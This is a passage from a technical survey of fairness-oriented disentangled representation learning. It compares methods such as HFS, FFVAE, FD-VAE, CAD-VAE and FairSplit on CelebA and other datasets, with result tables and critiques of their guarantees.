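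where α adjusts for the different scales of the factors. The smaller σ is, the closer the combinations lie to a straight line. The researchers set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range and also included the uncorrelated case. They drew all other factors uniformly.

They trained the six methods of the 2019 benchmark with six penalty strengths and five seeds each, giving 180 models per version of the data and 2,880 in all. They trained another 1,380 models on pairs of images.

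To measure how entangled two factors are, they trained gradient-boosted trees to predict each factor from the code and recorded how important each dimension was. They then linked every factor to the dimensions whose importance exceeded a threshold. The pairwise entanglement score is the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected through shared dimensions. The averages were as follows, with the median for the other pairs of factors in brackets:

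| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two joints of the robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

On 3DShapes, the strongest correlation raised the score almost fivefold. The increases on dSprites and MPI3D were much smaller, probably in part because the methods separate factors poorly on those datasets even without correlation.

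The most disentangled of the 180 models trained on 3DShapes images with strongly correlated size and angle learned something close to the sum and difference of these two factors. One dimension changed size and angle together along the line of the correlation, and another changed them in the perpendicular direction.

Unfairness, measured with one factor of the pair as the target and the other as the sensitive attribute, also rose with the correlation. Disentanglement scores for the whole code showed no clear trend with correlation strength. Even when the researchers computed the scores for the two correlated factors alone, only DCI tracked the entanglement. In 2018, Chen and colleagues concluded from MIG that beta-TCVAE could separate correlated factors of 3D faces. Träuble and colleagues' results cast doubt on that kind of evidence.

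### Requiring only that every combination be possible

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models. They tested up to three correlated pairs of factors at once, as well as a setting where one factor correlates with all the others. The latter setting is the closest to face data, since sex in CelebA correlates with makeup, lipstick, beards and neckties.

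Their method, HFS, replaces independence with a weaker requirement: any value of one latent dimension may occur with any value of another, however rarely. It works on one batch of images at a time:

1. The encoder computes the mean codes of the images.
2. For each pair of dimensions, the algorithm combines every value of one dimension in the batch with every value of the other.
3. It finds the combination that lies farthest from any actual code.
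4. The encoder trains to reduce these distances, added up over all pairs of dimensions.

If the factors have limited ranges, a code made of their sum and difference has a large distance, because the highest sums occur only with differences near zero.

The researchers trained on correlated images and computed DCI Disentanglement on uncorrelated ones. The medians for a beta-VAE, without and with the HFS penalty, were as follows:

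| Dataset and method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, beta-VAE | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.556 | 0.371 | 0.380 |
| 3DShapes, with HFS | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.479 | 0.635 |
| dSprites, beta-VAE | 0.322 | 0.095 | 0.075 | – | 0.114 |
| dSprites, with HFS | 0.499 | 0.197 | 0.173 | – | 0.158 |
| MPI3D, beta-VAE | 0.256 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.116 | 0.118 |
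| MPI3D, with HFS | 0.328 | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.143 | 0.161 |

These results confirm that correlation harms disentanglement, but the size of the effect varies a lot. With one correlated pair of factors, beta-VAE's score fell by more than two-thirds on dSprites but did not change on 3DShapes, possibly because DCI averages over the whole code. HFS helped in every setting but did not match its score on uncorrelated data. On MPI3D, the best β was zero, so the KL penalty did not help there.

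The HFS distance needs no labels and correlates with the disentanglement scores, so it could help to choose among trained models. This relationship weakens as the correlations between factors get stronger.

Newer methods rely on the same requirement. The orthogonality theorem of Simon and colleagues covers dependent factors only under this requirement. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, drop the independence penalty and build new codes by taking some dimensions from one image's code and the rest from another's. One loss uses a pretrained diffusion model (a type of image generator) to assess whether the decoded mixture looks realistic, and a second checks that encoding the mixture returns the same code. Jung and colleagues report the best DCI among the attribute-separation methods they compared, on datasets such as 3DShapes,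 whose factors are independent.

The method could work poorly on faces. CelebA contains hardly any men in heavy makeup, so a diffusion model trained on it may score a correct mixture as unrealistic and push the encoder to represent makeup and sex together.

### Repair with paired images

Pairs of images give more information than single images, since a pair that differs only in size shows the effect of size alone. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, introduced Ada-GVAE, an adaptive method that averages the latent dimensions two images seem to share. The theorem that motivates the method assumes independent factors, so it gives no guarantee when the factors are correlated.

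Träuble and colleagues therefore tested Ada-GVAE on correlated versions of 3DShapes, using pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. When one of the two correlated factors changed, they drew its new value from those that usually occur with the other factor's value, so the change was typically small and no pair broke the correlation.

The models were much more disentangled than the unsupervised ones and often reached a perfect DCI score, whatever the strength of the correlation. Unfairness fell sharply and sometimes reached zero. An accurate classifier could not have an unfairness score of zero on correlated test images, so the researchers presumably tested with independent factors. On real data, the difference in base rates would remain.

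The result also held for 1,020 models trained on pairs with larger changes. For 720 of them, the researchers assumed that a hidden common cause produces the correlation, so they could change either factor freely. For the other 300, they assumed that one factor causes the other, and they could change only the cause freely.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) show theoretically, in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, that changes to a few factors at a time identify the factors even if the factors are not independent and their continuous joint distribution is unknown. If the changes always affect separate blocks of factors, the method recovers only the blocks. If two blocks overlap in a single factor, it recovers that factor on its own.

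Such pairs are hard to obtain. Träuble and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to change a person's sex or race to create a pair that differs only in that attribute. Pairs of photographs of the same person can at best separate a block for expression from a block for all the person's permanent traits.

That might be enough for predicting smiles, because a user could delete the whole permanent block without knowing which part of it represents sex. The expression block would still reveal sex to the extent that women smile more often. If the target were itself permanent, such as face shape, deleting the permanent block would remove the target too.

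### Repair with a few labels

Labels can also repair a code after training. Träuble and colleagues used a small number of images with known values for the two correlated factors:

1. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the labels to find the two latent dimensions that hold the correlated factors.
2. They fitted a linear regression that predicts both factors from these two dimensions.
3. They replaced the two dimensions with the regression's predictions.

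On 3DShapes with σ = 0.2, 100 labels cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 for the other pairs. With σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10.

So few labels are enough because the code mixed the factors in a regular way without losing them. In the example of s and t, s equals 0.95 times the sum plus 0.32 times the difference, so the regression has only two weights to learn for each factor. The trained model could also reconstruct scenes with combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in training, and the codes for these scenes extended the same regular grid.

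Linear regression fails if the correlated factors are spread over more than two dimensions, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour. A small neural network did better in such cases but needed more labels. With 1,000 labels, it reduced the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, and for colour and viewing angle from 0.25 to 0.20. The researchers drew these labelled images from a balanced distribution, so someone repairing a learned representation of faces would have to find enough examples of the rare combinations.

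This repair needs few labels, but they must include the sensitive attribute. It is also harder for sex in faces than for size in 3DShapes, because sex affects hair, makeup and facial hair, which may occupy several dimensions. Even a perfect repair gives the user the disentangled code (s, t), and t still predicts the group correctly 80% of the time. To reach parity, the user would also have to subtract 0.8s from t.

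### Independence within each label

Even with labels for every image, requiring independent blocks does harm. Funke and colleagues proved that if two factors are correlated, forcing the two blocks of the code to be independent makes at least one of them lose information about its factor. They calculated the loss for two normal factors with a correlation of 0.8 and noisy observations. The table shows how much of the factors' variance a linear model explains:

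| Training | Same correlation (0.8) | No correlation in test data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels, with independent blocks | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels, with conditionally independent blocks | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Training on labels alone works well while the factors are correlated, because the model uses each factor to correct for noise in the other. It does worse once the correlation disappears. Enforcing conditional independence lowers accuracy by one point on the correlated data, but accuracy then stays the same when the correlation disappears.

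For faces, conditional independence means that the smiling block and the sex block are independent among people who smile and among those who don't. The full condition also requires independence within each sex. Training uses a discriminator, as in FactorVAE, but shuffles blocks only between images with the same label.

If the sex block determines sex, the condition implies that predictions made from the smiling block have the same error rate for men and women among people who are smiling, and also among people who aren't. This is equalized odds, not demographic parity, so the gap in predicted smiling rates due to different base rates remains.

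Funke and colleagues also selected CelebA photographs so that "Male" and "Smiling" had a correlation of 0.8, so most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. A classifier trained on labels alone misclassified 49% of the rare non-smiling men, while the conditional method misclassified 25%. *CAD-VAE*, a 2025 method that uses labels, instead puts the information shared by the target and the sensitive attribute into a separate block.

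Conditioning on a label works only if the label captures all the relevant variation. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives an example from activity recognition. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one user may stroll while another walks briskly. If training makes the activity block independent of the user among all "walking" examples, the block loses the difference between the two. That difference helps tell brisk walking from running.

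The same could happen with smiles. If broad smiles are more common among women and closed-mouth smiles among men, conditioning on the smiling label would remove information that helps recognise a closed-mouth smile.

Hu and Chen's CoDID alternates between grouping the examples under each label into clusters and making the blocks independent within each cluster. Errors in one step can make the other worse. For example, if a cluster contains two kinds of walking that are common among different users, enforcing independence blurs them further and makes the next clustering less accurate. CoDID therefore learns weights that counteract the mismatch and uses them to decide which clusters to split. On average over seven datasets, it beat the best competing method by 7.8% in accuracy on tests with changed correlations or unfamiliar data. It needs labels for the attributes but not for the kinds of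 variation within them.

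## Splits trained with sensitive labels

When every training example is labeled with its sensitive attribute, the loss can assign that attribute to a chosen part of the representation, so the developer doesn't have to find out after training where it ended up. Creager and colleagues designed such a loss in 2019 for the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE). Later methods are mostly attempts to improve how FFVAE handles information shared by the sensitive attribute and the target.

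### How FFVAE gives each attribute its own dimension

FFVAE's code has two parts, written [z, b]. The vector b has one entry for each sensitive attribute, such as "Male", "Eyeglasses" and "Chubby" for labeled photographs, and z holds everything else. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of z, as in an ordinary VAE, but a single number without noise for each entry of b.

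Each entry of b doubles as a prediction of its attribute a_j:

P(a_j = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b_j))

A value of 2.2 for the "Male" entry means a probability of 90%, and a value of −2.2 means 10%. Training maximises

E[ log p(x|z,b) + α · log p(a|b) ] − γ · KL( q(z,b) ‖ q(z) · ∏_j q(b_j) ) − KL( q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b) )

The first and last terms are the reconstruction and KL terms of a VAE. The α term is large when each b_j predicts its attribute well. The γ term is a total correlation that treats z as one block, so the entries of z may depend on one another as long as z as a whole is independent of b. A discriminator estimates the γ term as in FactorVAE, except that the algorithm shuffles z as a whole and each b_j separately.

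The encoder then serves many tasks:

1. The developer trains the encoder on photographs and their sensitive attributes, without any target labels, and freezes it.
2. For a task that should not depend on sex, the developer deletes the "Male" entry of b or replaces it with noise. For a task that should not depend on combinations of sex and eyeglasses, both entries go.
3. A classifier for the target trains on the rest of the code.
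4. For a new photograph, the encoder computes the code from the pixels alone, so nobody has to record the person's sex.

Step 2 is also meant to protect subgroups. A classifier can be fair on average to women and to Black people but unfair to older Black women.

Deleting b_j gives demographic parity only if b_j contains all the information the code has about the attribute. If the "Male" entry predicts sex correctly for 90% of the photographs, z can be independent of that entry and still contain information about sex in the other 10%. The α term is therefore as important for fairness as the γ term.

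If FFVAE met both requirements perfectly, it would produce the code that gave parity in the example of two factors correlated at 0.8. With b equal to s, z can keep at most t − 0.8s of the smile t while staying independent of b.

The two terms conflict when the sensitive attributes are correlated with one another, because independent entries of b cannot all predict correlated attributes perfectly. For their CelebA experiment, Creager and colleagues chose three attributes that are only weakly correlated.

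### A biased version of dSprites

Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on DSpritesUnfair, their version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position are correlated. They drew each combination with a probability proportional to

i_S / 3 + (i_X / 32)³

where i_S is the index of the shape and i_X that of the position, and they drew the other factors uniformly. They then reduced every factor to two values, such as left and right half of the image.

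The paper describes the correlation as positive, but the formula as printed adds the two terms, which makes the correlation negative. Squares then lie in the right half more often than ellipses and hearts do, by 31 percentage points if the indices start at 0 and by 9 if they start at 1. The parity gap depends on the size of this difference, not its sign, and the size is modest compared with the 40-point gap in CelebA's "Attractive" label.

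The task was to predict which half of the image the object was in without depending on shape, scale, or combinations of the two. Creager and colleagues compared FFVAE with beta-VAE, FactorVAE (equivalent to α = 0) and a version with γ = 0. When the sensitive attribute was shape, FFVAE removed almost all of the parity gap and lost very little accuracy. None of the baselines reduced the gap by more than about 0.05.

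The baselines also used labels. For beta-VAE and FactorVAE, the researchers deleted the dimension most correlated with the sensitive attribute, or the two most correlated for a combination of attributes. The comparison therefore tests whether labels are enough to repair an unsupervised code when they are used only to choose which dimensions to delete, and here they were not.

Creager and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict shape from the code without the shape entry and, as a reference, another to predict it from the true values of the other five factors. With α = 0, shape was slightly harder to predict from this code than from the five factors, and larger values of α made it harder still. The α term thus drew information about shape into b and helped remove it from the rest of the code.

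Increasing γ raised the mutual information gap when α was at least 300 but lowered it when α was 200 or less, probably because training became unstable.

### Mixed results on neighbourhoods and faces

Communities & Crime is a table of 1,994 neighbourhoods with 120 statistics each. Creager and colleagues treated three of them as sensitive: the share of Black residents, the average income of Black residents, and the share of people who don't speak English well. The target was the rate of violent crime. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines at the same parity gap, though not for every combination of sensitive attributes. FactorVAE was usually the best baseline.

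On CelebA, the researchers compared FFVAE with beta-VAE at predicting "Heavy Makeup", which correlates strongly with "Male", for three groups and 12 combinations of two attributes. Neither method was better in every case. For men without eyeglasses, FFVAE was more accurate at every level of the parity gap. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing eyeglasses, no FFVAE setting gave a small gap.

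Two difficulties appeared only with faces. The discriminator did not scale to this larger problem, so the researchers replaced it with the minibatch estimate from beta-TCVAE. They also had to train the classifiers on sampled codes, because mean codes gave higher accuracy but much larger parity gaps.

### FD-VAE: a third block for shared information

Lipstick in a photograph is correlated with both the person's sex and whether annotators called them attractive. FFVAE has to encode such a cue either in b, where it is removed along with sex and the classifier can't use it, or in z, where the classifier can use it to infer sex.

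In *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment* (2021), Park, Hwang and colleagues add a block for it. Their FD-VAE has 20 dimensions for the target, 20 for the sensitive attribute and 20 for what the two share. Training combines the VAE loss and a total correlation penalty between the blocks with four classifiers:

- Two classifiers predict the target from the target block and the sensitive attribute from the sensitive block. The encoder trains to help them.
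- Two adversaries try to predict the sensitive attribute from the target block and the target from the sensitive block. The encoder trains to make them fail.

Shared information in either block helps an adversary, so the encoder has to move it out of both. The decoder still needs it to rebuild the photograph, so the encoder has to put it in the shared block.

After training, the developer freezes the encoder and drops the sensitive block. A single network layer converts the shared block into a new vector, while another adversary tries to predict the sensitive attribute from that vector. The classifier receives the sum of this filtered vector and the target block.

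Park and colleagues tested FD-VAE on CelebA with "Attractive" as the target and "Male" as the sensitive attribute. The equal opportunity gap in the table is the difference between the true positive rates for men and women. The equalized odds gap averages this with the difference between their true negative rates. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the four combinations of sex and label.

| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap | Balanced accuracy |
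|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 27.2 | 28.7 | 65.3% |
| Beta-VAE | 21.1 | 22.1 | 64.6% |
| FactorVAE | 20.7 | 23.4 | 64.9% |
| FFVAE | 15.0 | 16.6 | 59.2% |
| FFVAE with target labels | 15.6 | 17.2 | 63.2% |
| Adversarial training, no split | 7.6 | 10.7 | 62.8% |
| FD-VAE | 1.3 | 4.9 | 63.5% |

FD-VAE had by far the smallest gaps, and its accuracy was close to that of the other methods, but all the accuracies were low, given that guessing scores 50%. On UTKFace, a collection of 23,705 faces labeled by age, sex and ethnicity, the equalized odds gap for predicting whether someone is under 35 was 17.2 points with FFVAE and 2.9 with FD-VAE. FD-VAE's accuracy on a balanced test set was 54.1%, against 60.7% for the ordinary VAE. Guessing would have no gap, so FD-VAE's small gap is weak evidence that it preserves useful information.

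Even when error-rate gaps are small, a parity gap remains if base rates differ. Shkabrii and colleagues put the base-rate gap for "Attractive" at 40 points, which corresponds to about 68% of women and 28% of men being labelled attractive. With the error rates that Park and colleagues report, this implies a parity gap of roughly 16 points for FD-VAE, 24 for FFVAE and 41 for the ordinary VAE.

The ablation study, which adds the components one at a time, suggests that the third block contributes less than the name of the method implies:

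| Version | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 15.0 | 16.6 | 62.2% |
| With the four classifiers, but no shared block | 3.4 | 5.7 | 64.1% |
| With a shared block that the final classifier ignores | 1.8 | 2.1 | 60.3% |
| With a shared block that the final classifier uses unfiltered | 19.8 | 20.8 | 67.1% |
| Complete FD-VAE | 1.3 | 4.9 | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the classifiers and adversaries, which use labels for both the target and the sensitive attribute. Adding the shared block and its filter left accuracy at 64.1% and improved equalized odds by only 0.8 points. The shared block did collect information about both the target and the sensitive attribute, as intended, since using it unfiltered raised both accuracy and the fairness gaps.

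### CAD-VAE: independence given the shared block

CAD-VAE has a similar layout, with a fourth block (z_X) for everything irrelevant to both labels. Of the model's 512 dimensions, 32 are for the target (z_Y), 32 for the sensitive attribute (z_S), 32 for what they share (z_R) and the remaining 416 for z_X. One classifier predicts the target from z_Y and z_R, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from z_S and z_R.

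Because informative blocks for correlated attributes cannot be fully independent, *CAD-VAE* aims instead for predictions ŷ and ŝ that are independent given z_R. The natural measure of failure is the conditional mutual information

I(ŷ; z_S | z_R) = H(ŷ | z_R) − H(ŷ | z_S, z_R)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about ŷ. The method also uses the mirror image of this term, with ŝ and z_Y. Two opponent classifiers estimate how well z_S predicts the target and how well z_Y predicts the sensitive attribute, and the encoder trains to make both as uncertain as possible. A further loss keeps z_R from absorbing all the information about either label.

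The opponents receive only one block each, so the method maximises H(ŷ | z_S) instead of H(ŷ | z_S, z_R). The first is an upper bound on the second, so raising it doesn't guarantee that the second rises. Suppose z_Y and z_S are copies of the same coin toss, z_R is a separate toss, and the classifier predicts a smile exactly when z_Y and z_R differ. Then z_S alone carries no information about the prediction, and the loss is at its minimum, but z_S and z_R together determine the prediction. CAD-VAE's total correlation penalty discourages such copies, but the full loss still doesn't guarantee that H(ŷ | z_S, z_R) rises.

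This matters less than it seems for the later classifier, which receives only z_Y. Its protection depends on whether z_Y reveals the sensitive attribute, which the other opponent tests directly. That protection is only as good as the opponent, because a stronger classifier may find clues the opponent missed.

In the CelebA experiment with "Smiling" as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute, *CAD-VAE* reports these results, where the equalized odds gap is the larger of the two error-rate differences:

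| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairDisCo | 83.9% | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| FFVAE | 89.2% | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| ODVAE | 88.6% | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| CAD-VAE | 92.3% | 2.1 | 11.2 |
| FADES | 91.8% | 3.4 | 13.5 |

FairDisCo makes the whole code independent of the sensitive attribute, ODVAE gives the two blocks perpendicular priors, and FADES is an earlier method with a shared block. CAD-VAE was the most accurate and had the smallest equalized odds gap, but its parity gap was larger than FFVAE's. CAD-VAE and FFVAE have different aims. A classifier that makes equally few errors for both sexes reproduces most of the 16-point difference in the smiling labels, while FFVAE tries to remove everything associated with sex. The researchers also tuned every method for equalized odds, which favours CAD-VAE on that measure.

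With "Attractive" as the target, CAD-VAE reached 77.3% accuracy, with an equalized odds gap of 26.8 points and a parity gap of 29.0. It did better than FFVAE on all three measures (74.9%, 35.9 and 31.0), but its gaps were still large, so the shared block did not prevent bias when the target and the sensitive attribute were strongly correlated.

The decoder gives some idea of what z_R holds. Replacing a face's z_S and z_R with those of another person changed the apparent sex and added makeup to women or a moustache to men. The target and sex share these cues in CelebA. The final classifier cannot use them because it never receives z_R.

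The ablation tested CAD-VAE on top of a frozen image encoder, using FACET, a fairness benchmark for image recognition. The complete method was 70.0% accurate on the worst-off group. This fell to 20.4% without the opponents' loss and to 24.0% without the loss that controls z_R, although average accuracy stayed between 64% and 68%. The ablation removed losses but kept the shared block, so it doesn't measure what the block adds.

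### FairSplit: a learned mask

FairSplit (Shkabrii and colleagues, October 2026) drops the decoder and uses an ordinary classifier whose code passes through a mask of zeros and ones. Dimensions where the mask is one form the Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and the rest form the Sensitive Space. Neither space has a preset size.

A mask of zeros and ones cannot learn by gradient descent, so the algorithm alternates between updating the network and recomputing the mask. For each dimension, let V_y be its variation among examples with the same target label and V_s its variation among examples in the same sensitive group. The mask value b, relaxed to any number between 0 and 1, minimises

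b² · V_y + (1 − b)² · V_s

Setting the slope to zero gives b · V_y = (1 − b) · V_s, and therefore

b = V_s / (V_y + V_s)

The algorithm smooths this value over many minibatches and rounds it. A dimension therefore goes to the Fair Space when V_y is smaller than V_s, which means the target explains more of the dimension's variance than the sensitive attribute does.

This rule alone doesn't make the Fair Space fair. If smiling explains 40% of a dimension's variance and sex explains 30%, then V_y is 0.6 and V_s is 0.7 as fractions of the total variance. The mask value is 0.54, so the dimension goes to the Fair Space along with much of its information about sex.

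FairSplit therefore also penalises dependence between the Fair Space and the sensitive attribute, using the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). HSIC compares all pairs of examples in a batch and is large when pairs with similar codes tend to belong to the same group. It needs no discriminator, and with a suitable similarity measure, such as FairSplit's Gaussian one, it is zero only when the codes and groups are fully independent. A second HSIC term, with the opposite sign, rewards dependence between the Sensitive Space and the sensitive attribute, so that information about sex is encoded there.

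### The bound on the parity gap

Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound for classifiers with a linear last layer:

gap in mean scores ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC

Here d is the number of dimensions in the Fair Space, K the number of target classes, B the largest weight in the last layer, and c a constant that grows as the rarest groups become rarer. HSIC in this formula uses a simpler, linear similarity, which turns it into the sum of the squared covariances between the fair dimensions and the group memberships. The proof has three steps:

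1. The distance between two groups' mean scores is at most c times the square root of the HSIC between the scores and the sensitive attribute.
2. Because the last layer is linear, the covariances of the scores with the groups are the covariances of the fair dimensions multiplied by the layer's weights.
3. The size of that product is at most the size of the weights times the size of the covariances. The layer has K · d active weights, none larger than B, so their overall size is at most B · √(K · d).

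With two groups, step 1 is an equality, so all the slack comes from step 3. On trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the actual gap on the Adult dataset, 2.4 times on CelebA, 5.5 times on UTKFace and 14.3 times on COMPAS. In COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, the smallest of the four groups makes up 5% of the data and the constant c is about 20, compared with 2.9 for men and women in CelebA.

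The size of the Fair Space has a mild effect on the bound. Shrinking the space from 512 dimensions to 334, as happened on CelebA, lowers the bound by 19% if nothing else changes.

The bound applies to mean scores, but demographic parity is defined by the rates of positive predictions. Suppose half the men have a score of +1 and half −1, while 80% of women have +0.5 and 20% have −2. Both means are zero, and so are the linear HSIC and the bound. But if a positive score means a predicted smile, the classifier predicts smiles for 50% of men and 80% of women. The bound is also computed from the weights and the data after training, so a developer can't use it to guarantee in advance that the gap will be small.

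### FairSplit's results

Shkabrii and colleagues compared FairSplit with ordinary training and with seven other methods for training a fair classifier. For each method, they chose the setting with the smallest parity gap on validation data among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary classifier's average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones). The table shows some of the results for CelebA, with "Attractive" as the target, and for Adult, a dataset of 45,222 people in which the target is an income above $50,000. The sensitive attribute is sex in both. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the two error-rate differences.

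| Method | CelebA: parity gap | CelebA: equalized odds gap | CelebA: average precision | Adult: parity gap | Adult: equalized odds gap | Adult: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 76.7 |
| Adversarial training | 45.9 | 57.1 | 84.9 | 6.1 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| HSIC penalty on predictions | 23.9 | 11.6 | 81.3 | 1.9 | 31.1 | 73.0 |
| DiffMCDP (penalty on differences in score distributions) | 20.4 | 9.8 | 80.6 | 3.0 | 28.4 | 73.6 |
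| FairSplit | 18.3 | 5.2 | 80.4 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 72.9 |

FairSplit's lead in parity over the best alternative was small. On Adult, another method, DRAlign, had a slightly smaller parity gap, at 0.7 points. FairSplit's advantage was clearer in error rates, because the other methods reached parity on Adult by making the equalized odds gap much larger.

FairSplit also reduced the parity gap when there were more than two groups or classes. On UTKFace, with three age classes and three racial groups, the gap fell from 27.9 to 12.6 points. On COMPAS, with four combinations of sex and age, it fell from 35.2 to 16.8.

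One experiment tested the promise behind FFVAE, that a fair code stays fair for new tasks. The researchers trained a Fair Space to predict high cheekbones from the features of a frozen CLIP image encoder. They then trained a new linear classifier on it to predict whether a person looks young, without using sex labels in this step. The parity gap was 9.1 points, versus 21.4 for an ordinary code, and average precision fell from 96.5 to 93.1. The result is encouraging but covers only one pair of tasks on one dataset.

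The ablation study separates the effect of the split from that of the independence penalty:

| Version | CelebA: parity gap | CelebA: average precision | UTKFace: parity gap | UTKFace: F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 84.5 | 27.9 | 73.8 |
| HSIC penalty on the whole code, no split | 26.6 | 80.7 | 17.8 | 71.8 |
| Mask, but no losses on the Sensitive Space | 22.2 | 80.1 | 15.3 | 71.1 |
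| Complete FairSplit | 18.3 | 80.4 | 12.6 | 70.4 |
| Split without the HSIC penalty on the Fair Space | 51.7 | 82.9 | 33.4 | 73.8 |

The HSIC penalty without a split accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement on CelebA and two-thirds on UTKFace. The split adds the rest, with almost no further loss of average precision on CelebA. Without the penalty on the Fair Space, the split does not help or makes results worse, although the CelebA figure is unreliable because one of its five runs collapsed into a constant prediction. As with FD-VAE, a penalty that uses labels and acts directly on the fair part matters more than separating out sensitive information.

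### A method that calls itself unsupervised

*FairDRL-ST* forecasts demand for transport, such as shared bicycles, in each cell of a city map. It describes its approach as unsupervised and says it needs no demographic group labels. However, its training requires the true values of the sensitive attribute, because a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from values that the network generates.

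By the definitions used for the other methods, FairDRL-ST has full sensitive labels, but its loss does not include a fairness measure. These labels are easier to get than labels for faces because they describe places instead of people. An income map of a city can supply them, so no one has to collect individual cyclists' incomes.

### The four designs compared

| | FFVAE | FD-VAE | CAD-VAE | FairSplit |
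|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for training the encoder | Sensitive attributes | Sensitive attribute and target | Sensitive attribute and target | Sensitive attribute and target |
| Where shared information goes | No place of its own | A shared block, which the classifier receives after filtering | A shared block, which the classifier does not receive | Whichever space each dimension belongs to, with a penalty on what remains in the Fair Space |
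| Guarantee | Parity if the remaining code is exactly independent of the attribute | None beyond that | None beyond that | Also an upper bound on the gap in mean scores, for linear classifiers |
| Result on CelebA | Mixed against beta-VAE for "Heavy Makeup" | "Attractive": equalized odds gap of 4.9 points, balanced accuracy of 63.5% | "Smiling": parity gap of 11.2 points, accuracy of 92.3% | "Attractive": parity gap of 18.3 points instead of 52.8, average precision of 80.4 instead of 84.5 |

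Only FFVAE trains its encoder without target labels, so its code is not specific to one target. The later methods are somewhat less flexible but get better results on a known target.

The figures in the last row can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different networks, targets and measures. Even the equalized odds gap has three definitions. On CelebA, FD-VAE's true positive rates differ by 1.4 points between men and women and its true negative rates by 8.6, so its gap is 5.0 points as an average, 8.6 as a maximum and 10.0 as a sum.

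The choice of network can matter even more. Park and colleagues and the *CAD-VAE* paper both tested FFVAE on CelebA with "Attractive" as the target and "Male" as the sensitive attribute. FFVAE's accuracy was 62.2% in one study and 74.9% in the other, and the larger of its two error-rate differences was 18.2 points in one and 35.9 in the other. Shkabrii and colleagues left the VAE-based splits out of their comparison, so no experiment covered here compares FairSplit with FFVAE, FD-VAE or CAD-VAE.

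### What the developers knew in advance

In all four studies, the researchers used sensitive labels both to train the model and to choose its settings. Creager and colleagues trained each method with many settings and plotted the best trade-offs between accuracy and parity on test data. Someone who must choose one setting in advance will usually get worse results than these. Park and colleagues reported each method's fairest result. The settings for CAD-VAE came from a grid search for the smallest equalized odds gap, and the settings for FairSplit were chosen using the parity gap on validation data. A company with sex labels for only a small sample could choose settings the way FairSplit's were chosen, but a company with no sex labels could not.

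The four studies also used a narrow range of data. All four used CelebA, and three used UTKFace. The tabular datasets range from 1,994 neighbourhoods to 45,222 people. In most of the face experiments, the sensitive attribute was binary sex, which annotators judged from the picture. None of the studies tested its split on medical scans or text, where the signs of a person's group may be subtler and harder to assign to one block.

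Each split protects only the attributes that someone chose and labeled before training. An FFVAE trained with labels for sex, eyeglasses and weight may encode age or skin color anywhere in z, and nothing in its loss discourages this. A developer who later finds that a classifier disadvantages older people has no age entry to delete, and would have to collect age labels and retrain the encoder.

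## Attempts to find the biased part without sensitive labels

Even if an encoder trained without labels put every factor in its own dimension, someone would still have to decide which dimensions form the biased part. Developers who lack sensitive labels usually have target labels, so several methods use those to look for the biased part. These methods rely on the assumption that makeup, for example, predicts smiling less reliably than mouth shape does.

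Researchers call a feature invariant if its relation to the target is the same in every environment, where an environment is a source of data such as a website, a hospital or a year. They call a feature spurious if that relation changes between environments, and these methods treat spurious features as the biased part. However, an invariant feature isn't always fair. If annotators in every collection labelled women as smiling more often than men by the same margin, sex would look invariant, and these methods would probably keep it.

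### Two processes with the same pooled data

A developer who knows which environment each example came from can check which relations change. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that without this information the target labels do not settle the matter. Their counterexample has a yes-or-no target y and two yes-or-no features. In a set of coloured digits, X₁ could be the digit's shape and X₂ its colour, red or green. The data come in equal parts from two environments, and either of two processes could have produced them:

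- In the shape-stable process, X₁ agrees with y in 75% of examples in both environments. X₂ agrees with y in 80% of examples in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
- In the colour-stable process, X₂ agrees with y in 85% of examples in both environments. X₁ agrees with y in 80% of examples in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

Whether one feature agrees with y is independent of whether the other does. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of examples of each kind:

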